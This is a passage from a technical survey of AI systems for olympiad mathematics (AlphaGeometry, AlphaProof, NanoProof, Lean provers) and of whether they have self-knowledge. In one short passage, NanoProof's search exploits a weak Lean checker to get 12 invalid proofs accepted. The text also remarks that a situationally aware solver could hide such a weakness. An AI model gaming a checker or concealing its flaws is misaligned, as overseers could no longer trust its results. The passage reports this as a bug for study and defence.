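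| Average gold medallist | | | 25.9 | 40.9 |

Chervonyi and colleagues tested whether broader training helps. They took a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, pretrained on public mathematical data, and trained it further on their theorems. They then compared it with a model of the same size trained only on the theorems. The pretrained model started with a lower loss, but both ended with about the same loss and solved about the same number of IMO problems. Translating all the theorems into English before training didn't change the score either. The pretrained model did suggest slightly different points, so adding it to the shared search improved the overall result.

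This is close to the controlled comparison needed to test whether mathematical ability comes with self-knowledge. Whatever the model learned from the public data, including anything about language models, gave it no advantage when it worked alone. The gain in the shared search came from variety, which a differently trained geometry network might also have added. But this is one comparison at a modest size, in a system where much of the performance comes from the engine and the search. A network solved two of the 26 problems that need extra points when it used only its most probable suggestion and no search.

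A general-purpose model helped more clearly with translating problems into the formal language. Chervonyi and colleagues gave Gemini a few dozen example translations, and it then successfully translated 33 of the 44 new problems that the language can express.

InternGeometry, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a language model a larger role. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, built it on the language model InternThinker-32B. At each step the model reasons in ordinary language, then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate claim, and the engine reports whether the step worked. The system makes 256 attempts per problem, each up to 200 steps long.

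InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2: the sixth problems of 2018 and 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues had attributed AlphaGeometry 2's failures on those two to techniques missing from its engine, such as inversion and the radical axis. Zhao and colleagues had added several theorems to InternGeometry's engine, including the power of a point, which is closely related to the radical axis. The two extra solutions could therefore be due to the engine, the language model or both. Most of the six unsolved problems involve inequalities or an arbitrary number of points, which such engines cannot handle.

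Zhao and colleagues emphasise that they used 13,000 training examples, 0.004% of AlphaGeometry 2's total. This count excludes InternThinker's earlier training. Solving problems also takes a lot of compute. An attempt produces 89,600 tokens on average, so 256 attempts at one problem produce about 23 million tokens, from a model roughly ten times the size of AlphaGeometry 2's. AlphaGeometry 2 runs many searches at once and its total compute is unknown, so nobody can say which system uses less. HAGeo needs a 64-core machine but no graphics processors.

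InternThinker probably has some identity knowledge, as most models trained on broad text do, but the experiments give no sign that this knowledge matters. The parts that mattered most helped it keep track of long work. When Zhao and colleagues removed the module that condenses the record of earlier steps, the score fell from 44 to 20. When they stopped the model from proposing intermediate claims, the score fell to 35, and removing the written reasoning as well lowered it to 23. A record of past steps is one ingredient of a planning self-model. But in InternThinker, ordinary code decides what the record keeps, and other code rejects repeated actions and overlong thinking. The model has to use a log of attempts on a diagram, which it could do without knowing what kind of thing made them.

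General-purpose models no longer need the engine to do well at the Olympiad. Chervonyi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 solved none of the 50 problems by itself. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that a system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 30 out of 42 points across all subjects at the 2026 IMO, one above the gold cutoff. The system wrote its proofs in ordinary language, with no formal prover or other tools, and used about 4,800 GPU-hours on the six problems.

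### Why the recipe stops at geometry

Trinh and colleagues write that their method needs a formal version of a field's objects and definitions, a way to sample random assumptions, a symbolic engine, and a traceback procedure. They think it could work in other fields, and they show how an inequality proof would fit it. They also warn that each requirement takes a lot of work to meet, and that formal versions of combinatorics in particular are at an early stage.

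The engine may be the hardest item to replace outside geometry. In geometry, it can list every consequence of its rules for a given diagram and stop. Once someone has added the right points, that list contains the answer to most Olympiad problems that the language can express. In number theory, the list may never end. For example, if n is even, then so are n + 2, n + 4 and so on. A theorem about every whole number also often needs an induction, and the hard part is finding the right statement to prove. Wu's method has a stricter limit because it relies on coordinates that can be any numbers. For polynomial equations in whole numbers, no general algorithm can decide whether a solution exists. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970.

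Combinatorics has a similar problem because its theorems are often about n objects for every n. AlphaGeometry 2's language cannot express such statements even in geometry, since it can describe a diagram with 20 points but not one with n points.

Small transformers trained from scratch have also produced new mathematics outside geometry, in problems where a computer can check the answer. One example is finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system evolves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Such a function proves that the system is stable, but there is no general method for finding one. In *Global Lyapunov Functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) made training data by choosing a function first and then building a system that it fits. Their transformer found new Lyapunov functions for non-polynomial systems, which existing solvers cannot handle.

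*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) alternated between a simple search for good constructions and a transformer that trained on the best ones and suggested new starting points for the search. This produced a counterexample to a thirty-year-old conjecture about how many edges one can delete from a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, without increasing the greatest distance between its corners. Anyone can verify the counterexample by checking the distances. A search for examples could not have proved the conjecture if it were true, because a proof would have to cover every dimension.

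## AlphaProof

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in Lean, including theorems about all whole numbers or all functions of some kind, which the geometry engines can't express. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

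AlphaProof's developers used Gemini, a general-purpose model, to write its training problems. A separate, much smaller network finds the proofs. It reads a proof state and writes one short tactic at a time. No stage of its training involved conversation.

### Eighty million statements from a million problems

Reinforcement learning needs far more formal problems than people have written by hand, so DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to translate mathematical problems written in ordinary language into Lean. Chen and Jiang report that about one million problems, from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, became about 80 million Lean statements.

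Many translations into Lean change the meaning of the original, but this does little harm in training. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that x² > x for every x > 1, and the translation leaves out the condition on x. The new statement is false, since x = 1/2 refutes it, but it is still a precise claim in Lean, so AlphaProof can learn by proving it false. Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof spend half of its training attempts trying to disprove statements.

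### A network that reads goals and writes tactics

The proving network is an encoder-decoder transformer with 3 billion parameters. The encoder takes up to 1,024 tokens of proof state, and the decoder outputs a tactic of at most 64 tokens, which is one or two lines of Lean. In the proof about even numbers, the input could be the goal `a + b = 2 * (m + n)` with the facts `hm` and `hn`, and the output could be `rw [hm, hn]`.

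The network also estimates how much work a goal still needs. It spreads its prediction over 64 possible values.

Hubert and colleagues pretrained the network on 300 billion tokens, which Chen and Jiang describe as code and mathematical text. They then trained it on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic that the human author used there. This stage took only 500 training steps, compared with 3 million for pretraining. By then the network could imitate people who write Lean, and the rest of its ability came from reinforcement learning.

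### Searching when a goal splits

AlphaProof explores a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. The network suggests six tactics for a state, and Lean runs them and rejects those that fail. The search then goes back to the top and works its way down again, many times over. At each state it chooses a tactic by adapting the rule from AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, shogi and Go. In outline, it picks the tactic t with the highest value of

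$$Q(t) + c\,P(t)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(t)}.$$

Q(t) is high if earlier visits suggest that t leads to a short proof, and P(t) is the probability that the network gave to t. N is the number of visits to the state, n(t) is the number of times the search has tried t, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as the search keeps trying the same tactic, so the search eventually tries others.

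Unlike a chess move, a tactic can leave several goals, all of which need proofs. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes an open prover that follows AlphaProof's design, gives the example of proving that n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. One tactic splits each number into two cases, where it is either zero or one more than some other number. This leaves four goals, such as the one where n is positive and m is zero.

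Lean lists these goals together, and most tactics work only on the first. AlphaProof gives each goal its own branch, so it can spend most of its effort on the hard one and reuse a proof if the same goal appears elsewhere. Some goals have to stay together because they share an unknown. To prove 2 ≤ 5 through an unknown number m, a prover needs both 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. If it proves 2 ≤ m alone by choosing m = 7, it can no longer prove m ≤ 5.

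A split also changes how the system measures difficulty. Kripner and Straka use the depth of the proof. A goal that one tactic finishes has depth 1, and if a tactic leaves goals g₁, g₂ and so on, then

$$d(g) = 1 + \max_i d(g_i).$$

If the four goals need 1, 1, 2 and 6 tactics in a row, the proof has depth 7 but contains 11 tactics. AlphaProof's search also passes back the value of the hardest subgoal, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers. This rewards proofs that break a problem into independent pieces.

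### Choosing what to practise

When AlphaProof proves or disproves a statement, the states and tactics from that proof become training data. A program called the matchmaker chooses which statement AlphaProof tries next, using weights based on its past results. A statement that AlphaProof settles only some of the time has a weight of 1, one it keeps failing to settle has 0.1, one it proves every time has 0.001, and one it has disproved has 0.

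A new statement gets 250 search steps, and this number rises by 17% after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000, which it reaches after 27 failures. The matchmaker is meant to keep the network working at the edge of its ability, but it requires only a record of wins and losses for each statement.

Kripner and Straka count 100,000 TPU-days for the translation and 80,000 for the reinforcement learning. A TPU-day is one day of running a TPU, Google's specialised AI chip.

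### Extra training for a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. A large language model writes variants of the problem, often millions of them, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

The second problem of the 2020 IMO shows what useful variants might look like. It gives four numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, and asks for a proof that

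$$(a + 2b + 3c + 4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

An easier variant uses only two numbers. Another drops the condition that the numbers are in decreasing order. This makes the claim false, because the left side gets close to 4 when d is nearly 1. Disproving this variant shows that any proof must use the ordering. A network trained on thousands of such variants should be better at suggesting tactics for the original.

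The extra training uses the same kind of loop, with more aggressive settings. Each variant starts with 125 search steps, and this number doubles after every failure, reaching 16,000 after seven. A quarter of the training data comes from Mathlib and the main training run, which probably helps keep the network from forgetting what it learned earlier.

### Results at rising amounts of computation

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past IMO problems and problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. They used search alone at the two smaller budgets and added test-time training at the two larger ones.

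| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days | 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
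| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The geometry score of 39.5% may be a misprint, since it matches the number theory score at the same budget and is higher than both geometry scores at larger budgets. Otherwise, every score rises with the budget. The step from 12 TPU-hours to 50 TPU-days multiplies the computation by 100 and also adds training on variants, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from that training.

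AlphaProof remains weak at combinatorics even at its largest budget, which is 360,000 times the smallest. This may be because combinatorics problems are awkward to state in Lean and often depend on clever constructions.

AlphaProof's proofs can be very short. Its proof of the 2020 inequality has two tactics. The first uses a library theorem about weighted averages, which gives

$$a^a b^b c^c d^d \le a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2.$$

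It is then enough to show that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < (a + b + c + d)³, since the right side equals 1. The second tactic applies one of Lean's automatic procedures for inequalities to this, with a few hints.

Other proofs look strange. In one about an integral, AlphaProof treats the possibility that no real numbers exist as a separate case. It also often names a variable `and`. The kernel accepts such proofs, and the reward did not depend on whether a person could follow them.

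### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and a number theory problem, while AlphaGeometry 2, the other system in the joint entry, solved the geometry problem. According to Google DeepMind, one of the problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest of the contest, and only five human contestants solved it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each solution full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

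Gemini also did a small part of the mathematics. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The second problem, for instance, asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with a certain property, and a Lean theorem has to state which pairs those are. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread that Wieser (2025) opened, a reader quotes the Nature paper's account of how DeepMind found these answers. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, suggested hundreds of candidate answers for four of the problems, and the correct answer was among them every time. For the second problem, it was the single pair (1, 1).

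AlphaProof still had to prove the right candidate, and it had trained equally on proving and disproving statements. Gemini found the answer to the one combinatorics problem among the four, but AlphaProof could not prove it. Guessing an answer can therefore be much easier than proving it, though on the other three problems AlphaProof would have had no true statement to prove without a correct guess.

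### What AlphaProof could know about itself

Gemini can say that it is an AI model. It wrote AlphaProof's training statements and suggested answers at the Olympiad, and a large language model also wrote the variants. There is no sign that any of this work required a model to know what it is. Translating "n is even" into Lean takes knowledge of English, mathematics and Lean, and AlphaProof would treat the resulting statement the same way if a person had written it. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes some later systems that reverse the roles, with Gemini agents calling AlphaProof on individual subgoals.

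The proving network's knowledge is harder to assess. Code and mathematical text are much narrower than a general web collection, but they include programs that train language models, often with explanatory comments, and papers on neural networks. Unless DeepMind removed such material, pretraining probably exposed the network to some facts about language models. But knowing what a language model is differs from knowing that one is a language model, and the text could have contained very little about AlphaProof.

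After pretraining, the network trained only on proof states and tactics. Reinforcement learning ran for a million steps of 4,096 examples each, or about four billion examples, many of them repeats. This training may have erased what the network had learned about AI, or that knowledge may remain in the parameters but no proof state elicits it.

Hubert and colleagues' supplementary data include no test of the network's knowledge of itself, and apparently nobody has run one. A simple test would give the pretrained network the beginning of a sentence about language models, see whether it continued sensibly, and repeat this after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily do this because DeepMind has not released the system. The network probably has no knowledge of its identity, but nobody has shown this.

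Situational awareness is even less likely, because the network's input contains almost no information about its situation. A proof state omits even the theorem's name, so the network would not receive a label such as `imo_2020_p2`. A given goal looks the same in training, on a benchmark and during the Olympiad.

The network's estimate of remaining difficulty is the closest it comes to self-assessment. The estimate depends on AlphaProof's own ability because the network trains on proofs that AlphaProof found. If AlphaProof learns a shorter way to prove some kind of goal, its estimates for similar goals should fall. But the estimate is a prediction about a goal, regardless of whose proof the goal comes from.

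AlphaProof's estimate of proof length also can't show that a goal is beyond the system. It is trained on successful attempts, in which every goal has a proof of known length, so even a hopeless goal gets a number in the usual range. Evidence that a problem is too hard builds up in the matchmaker as a series of failures, and the matchmaker responds by allowing a longer search. Ordinary code therefore detects repeated failure and sets how much more time to spend, tasks for which a human mathematician would use self-assessment and a planning self-model.

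### NanoProof, a small prover that anyone can rebuild

Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, built NanoProof to make a prover like AlphaProof available to groups without Google's resources. They released its data, code and parameters. NanoProof has one billion parameters and uses nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open code for training a small chatbot. It trains on mathematical text and then on Lean, instead of on conversations.

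Kripner and Straka pretrained their model on the first 10 billion tokens of a collection of mathematics and code, one-thirtieth of what AlphaProof had. They then trained it on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Reinforcement learning used about 97,000 machine-translated statements, compared with AlphaProof's 80 million, and took 45 hours on eight GPUs.

NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of Olympiad and undergraduate problems in formal languages. A problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The two most similar earlier provers scored lower, though they used about 90 and 7 times as much computation. Kripner and Straka say NanoProof can't yet handle IMO or Putnam problems.

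Provers that start from large pretrained language models do much better than NanoProof. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 88.1% and Seed-Prover 99.6%. This gap doesn't show that a strong solver needs broad pretraining, because NanoProof is also much smaller and had far less training. Kripner and Straka estimate that AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much computation as NanoProof, or 17,000 times as much counting only AlphaProof's reinforcement learning. They call it an open question whether small models with search can match large general models given equal computation. AlphaProof is better evidence of what a solver can do without broad pretraining, because its network of 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code, can solve very hard problems.

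NanoProof also shows that a prover of this kind has little need to judge its own work. It once proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) in 30 tactics, including one that tried to simplify sines and cosines, which the problem doesn't contain. A separate program deleted every unnecessary step, leaving three. In one training run this program shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Another program rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal the search was already trying to prove.

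NanoProof found 12 incorrect proofs that were accepted by the tool Kripner and Straka used to run Lean. The tool lets other programs apply tactics one at a time, and an early version didn't send each result to Lean's kernel. One of the 12 proofs was for a true statement, but Lean rejects that proof when it checks the whole file. Kripner and Straka added kernel checks after each tactic and now verify every finished proof separately.

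NanoProof's input did not mention the checker. A search that tries many tactics and keeps whatever passes can exploit a weak checker without any situational awareness. Removing a solver's knowledge of its circumstances would therefore not remove the need for a careful checker, though it would prevent the solver from using that knowledge to hide any weakness it found.

Because Kripner and Straka released everything, NanoProof is well suited to a controlled experiment that removes text about AI from its pretraining data. That data probably mentions AI, since web pages about mathematics include courses on statistics and machine learning. The whole pipeline takes a few GPUs about three days, so researchers could train several filtered and unfiltered copies and compare them on MiniF2F. The result would apply only to a small prover at this level of mathematics.

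## Lean provers made by retraining general language models

Many of the strongest Lean provers since 2025 are general-purpose language models that their developers retrained to write Lean. These models had first trained on a broad mix of text, whereas AlphaProof's proving network trained on code and mathematics from the start. Each prover therefore began its Lean training with everything the original model had learned, which may include facts about AI.

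DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025). Lin, Tang and colleagues (*Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025) retrained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. ByteDance does not name the model it retrained in *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025), and *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes further training of the first version. Harmonic writes in *Aristotle* (2025) only that it began with "a pretrained large language model". The table also includes Kimina-Prover, an open prover, with the score Lin and colleagues report.

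| Prover | Starting model | Added training | MiniF2F test | PutnamBench | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Lean proofs, some with written plans; reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 49 of 658 | – |
| Kimina-Prover | a model of about 70 billion parameters | proofs with reasoning added afterwards; reinforcement learning | 92.2% | – | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Qwen3-32B | another prover's proofs; repairs of failed proofs; reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 86 of 644 | – |
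| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Seed-Prover, parent unnamed | use of tools; reinforcement learning | 99.6% (first version) | 580 of 660 | 5 of 6 |
| Aristotle | unnamed language model | reinforcement learning on proofs found by search | – | – | 5 of 6 |

PutnamBench contains Putnam competition problems written in Lean, and its size has changed as its maintainers have updated it. Provers' scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of the MiniF2F test problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. Its proofs averaged about 6,750 tokens, including the written reasoning, so 8,192 attempts at one problem use about 55 million tokens.

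### From a plan with gaps to a trained prover

Ren and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, could plan a proof and state its steps in Lean, but such models struggled to write complete Lean proofs. They therefore had DeepSeek-V3 write the plan and a much smaller prover fill in the details, then trained a single model to do both.

The first problem of the 1992 IMO shows how this works. It concerns whole numbers 1 < p < q < r for which (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, and the Lean version asks for a proof that (p, q, r) must be (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). An informal plan starts by calling the quotient k. Since p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4,

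$$k < \frac{pqr}{(p-1)(q-1)(r-1)} = \Big(1+\tfrac{1}{p-1}\Big)\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{q-1}\Big)\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{r-1}\Big) \le 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot\tfrac{4}{3} = 4,$$

so k is 1, 2 or 3, and each value leads to an equation that one can solve.

The next step is a Lean skeleton, in which every step has a precise statement but `sorry` stands in for its proof. After a line that introduces k, a good skeleton for this problem could read:

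```
  have hk : k = 1 ∨ k = 2 ∨ k = 3 := by sorry
  have case1 : k ≠ 1 := by sorry
  have case2 : k = 2 → (p, q, r) = (3, 5, 15) := by sorry
  have case3 : k = 3 → (p, q, r) = (2, 4, 8) := by sorry
  rcases hk with h | h | h
  · exact absurd h case1
  · exact Or.inr (case2 h)
  · exact Or.inl (case3 h)
```

The last four lines combine the steps. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the four claims, even though nobody has proved any of them.

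Each gap then becomes a theorem of its own, with the earlier steps as extra assumptions. A prover with 7 billion parameters attempts these theorems one by one, and once it has proved them all, its proofs replace the `sorry` placeholders. Ren and colleagues looked for problems that the small prover could not solve whole but could solve in pieces. They joined each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, which gave them a few hundred examples of a plan followed by a Lean proof that carries it out. The gaps also served as training problems, easier than the original theorems. Kimina-Prover's developers instead started with finished proofs and had general-purpose models write reasoning that could have led to them.

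Ren and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the examples with plans and on a larger set of Lean proofs without reasoning. They had collected the larger set by expert iteration, a loop in which a model attempts many problems, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and retries the remaining problems.

Reinforcement learning came last. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, and Lean's check gave each proof a reward of 1 or 0. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same theorem:

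$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt i, and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the 32 rewards. If Lean accepts 8 of the 32 attempts, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If Lean accepts all 32 or none, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the theorem. This is why Ren and colleagues chose theorems that the fine-tuned model could prove only some of the time.

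The model often wrote a plan and then a Lean proof that didn't follow it. Early in training, Ren and colleagues penalised proofs that left out planned steps, and they report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems.

The finished prover's answer to the 1992 problem shows that its plans can still be poor. One step claims that pq + pr + qr is at least 4p + 4q + 4r, which is false for 2, 3 and 4 (26 against 36). The skeleton is also weak, since three of its steps are the easy bounds on p, q and r and the fourth repeats the whole theorem. Despite this, the Lean proof that follows works through the three values of k.

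For k = 3 and p = 2, the prover first concludes that no solution exists, then returns to the case, corrects its equation, and finds (2, 4, 8). This may be self-assessment, but the theorem's statement already names (2, 4, 8) as a possible solution, so the prover could have found the mistake by comparing its result with the statement.

Written reasoning clearly helps despite such errors. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the same 671-billion-parameter model solved 49 PutnamBench problems when its prompt asked for a plan first and 16 when it wrote Lean directly. A model can learn this kind of reasoning from the large amount of mathematics written in ordinary language, which probably explains much of the advantage of starting with a general-purpose model.

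### Repairing proofs with Lean's error messages

Lin and colleagues built Goedel-Prover-V2 by first training Alibaba's Qwen3 models on proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then training them to repair failed proofs. The model receives a failed proof with Lean's error messages and writes a new version.

Lin and colleagues call revising a proof in response to Lean's error messages self-correction. With 32 attempts per problem, it raised the larger model's score on PutnamBench from 43 to 57, though it also used more computation. It requires less self-assessment than the name suggests, because Lean finds the errors and the model only has to interpret them. The error messages would be the same if someone else had written the proof, and some of the training examples came from DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

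Lin and colleagues also generate new training problems from failures. When a proof attempt gets stuck, a Lean command called `extract_goal` turns the unfinished goal into a separate theorem. Since this theorem may be false, they add its negation to the training set as well. They had good reason to distrust failures. When people checked a sample of unsolved problems from an earlier dataset, they found that more than 80% were incorrect translations into Lean. If a prover estimated its ability from its failure rate on such problems, the estimate would be far too low.

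With 32 attempts per problem, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 84.6% of the MiniF2F test problems, slightly more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A model that small can store far less general knowledge, so much of what the larger model learned in pretraining was probably irrelevant to these problems. But the small model had learned from the larger one's proofs, and MiniF2F consists mostly of school-level competition problems.

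### Seed-Prover and the management of long work

Seed-Prover writes intermediate results as separate lemmas before it attempts the main theorem. This makes it easy to see which parts Lean has accepted and to collect lemmas from different attempts in one place. In its most compute-intensive mode, the system proposes roughly 5,000 conjectures about a problem and tries to prove or disprove each one.

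After some days, the collection contains several thousand proved lemmas. A program ranks them partly by how often Seed-Prover succeeded in proving them. The lemmas that Seed-Prover rarely proved were often crucial to the final proof, so the record of its failures helps determine which lemmas to use next. Ordinary code keeps that record, as it does in AlphaProof.

ByteDance's geometry solver, Seed-Geometry, had a second network that estimated difficulty by predicting how many steps remained in a proof. Its errors were so large that it could make extensive searches worse, and the developers left it out of the final system.

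Seed-Prover 1.5 can send a lemma to Lean, search Mathlib for a theorem with a given meaning, or run a Python program, and it decides when to use each tool. Each attempt allows at most 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens. If the prover reaches either limit, it can write a summary of what it tried and start again from the summary.

The reward was 1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. Over about 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 and the average length of an attempt from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000, while the success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Shorter attempts are less likely to reach the limit, so the model may have learned to keep track of its budget. A simpler explanation is that it became better at mathematics and needed less trial and error.

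The prover searched Mathlib about ten times per attempt on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems, but only once or twice on Putnam problems. Later versions searched less and still proved more, and the developers suggest that the model had absorbed results it used to look up. Skipping a search for a result it has already learned is a modest kind of self-assessment, but the model need not represent what it knows to do this. It could skip the search simply because it can now produce the right theorem's name directly.

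For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 combines three models:

- a natural-language prover, which writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English and started as ByteDance's general-purpose model Doubao-Seed-1.6
- a sketch model, which turns that proof into a Lean skeleton with at least three lemmas
- the Lean prover, which tries to prove or disprove each lemma

If the Lean prover can't settle a lemma, the system treats it as a new theorem and starts the process again. If the prover disproves a lemma, the sketch model revises the skeleton. The system solved 580 PutnamBench problems, using at most 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. The developers list 15 open problems it solved from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, but describe them as relatively simple.

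### How Aristotle reached gold-medal level

Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a result equivalent to a gold medal, with proofs that Lean or Aristotle's own geometry solver could check. Like AlphaProof, Aristotle searches through possible tactics. It also reasons in ordinary language, both inside the search and in a separate process that supplies the search with lemmas.

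A single large transformer suggests what to try next and estimates whether a proof state is provable. Its input contains the state, the steps that led there and, when available, a proof in ordinary language. Before each suggestion, the model reasons for as long as the goal seems to require, then writes one or more tactics with comments.

As in AlphaProof, a tactic can leave several goals that all need proofs. If the search splits the 1992 problem into k = 1, k = 2 and k = 3, any one of them can sink the attempt. Harmonic treats the search as a game, which in outline looks like

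$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{s' \in a(s)} V(s'),$$

where V(s) is the estimated chance of proving state s, and a(s) is the set of states that remain after step a. Suppose one step leaves goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.2, and another leaves goals with chances of 0.5 and 0.6. The search prefers the second step, because its hardest goal looks easier, and then works on that hardest goal first. This avoids spending hours on easy goals when the hard one might be impossible. The real formula also encourages the search to try uncertain options. The search can also try to prove the negation of a goal, so it can abandon false ones.

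In the separate process, the model first writes an informal proof. It then breaks the proof into a series of short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean, using Lean's error messages to correct them. The search tries to prove the lemmas first, then the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the system marks which lemmas it proved and asks the model for a new list, noting that the strategy may have been wrong or the lemmas too big.

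The informal proofs usually contain gaps, and some lemmas lose their meaning in translation, but enough useful lemmas remain for the process to work better than search alone. At large scale, Harmonic also retrains the model between rounds on the model's attempts at the problem and the lemmas. Before the contest, this let Aristotle solve difficult problems that it could not solve with the same amount of search but no retraining. A separate solver based on AlphaGeometry's design handles geometry.

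Aristotle's use of its earlier steps and its own comments bears on self-knowledge. Harmonic found that including the earlier steps helped the model avoid going round in circles, even though a proof state in principle contains everything needed to choose the next tactic. The comments also help because they remain visible after each step, while the model's longer reasoning disappears. Harmonic forced the model to write comments early in training, and it later kept writing them under reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's largest model also often added comments to its Lean code when its prompt did not ask for reasoning. Records of past steps and short notes help with long work, as they did for InternGeometry, but these notes describe the mathematics, not the system that wrote them.

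Aristotle also comes closer to self-assessment than AlphaProof, whose difficulty estimate was trained only on successful proofs. Harmonic trained Aristotle's estimate on proved states and on states the system had disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. The estimate therefore reflects what Aristotle itself has been able to prove, but like AlphaProof's, it is still a judgement about a goal.

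### What survives of the parent's self-knowledge

Apparently nobody has published a test of what any of these provers know about themselves. Their training and prompts allow some guesses.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained from a base model, so it probably inherited general facts about language models from pretraining but no training in how to introduce itself. The reasoning it learned from DeepSeek-V3, a finished general-purpose model, consisted of proof plans, which were unlikely to mention the model that wrote them.

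Goedel-Prover-V2 probably inherited more. It started from Qwen3-32B, which is the name of a finished assistant, and Lin and colleagues use it as one when they prompt it to solve problems and write easier or harder variants. They sometimes call it the "base model", but they seem to mean only the model they started from. The starting models of Seed-Prover and Aristotle are unnamed, so nobody outside the companies can say whether they were base models or assistants.

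Lin and colleagues also did something that may have preserved what the assistant knew. Later training made Goedel-Prover-V2 more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so it became less likely to succeed at least once in 32. To restore variety, they averaged the trained model with its parent:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{0} + \alpha\,\theta.$$

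If training has changed a parameter from 2 to 3 and α is 0.6, the final value is 2.6. Lin and colleagues repeated this averaging after several stages of training, each time moving the prover part of the way back towards the assistant.

Averaging also suggests an experiment that would take little compute. Since the prover and its parent are both public, researchers could create a series of models between the two and give each one the same theorems and the same questions about itself. If answers about identity got worse along the series while mathematical scores rose, that would be evidence that mathematical ability can improve without self-knowledge. A prover that answers "Who are you?" with Lean code may still know the answer but have lost the habit of conversation, so researchers would also need the sentence-completion test that would suit AlphaProof.

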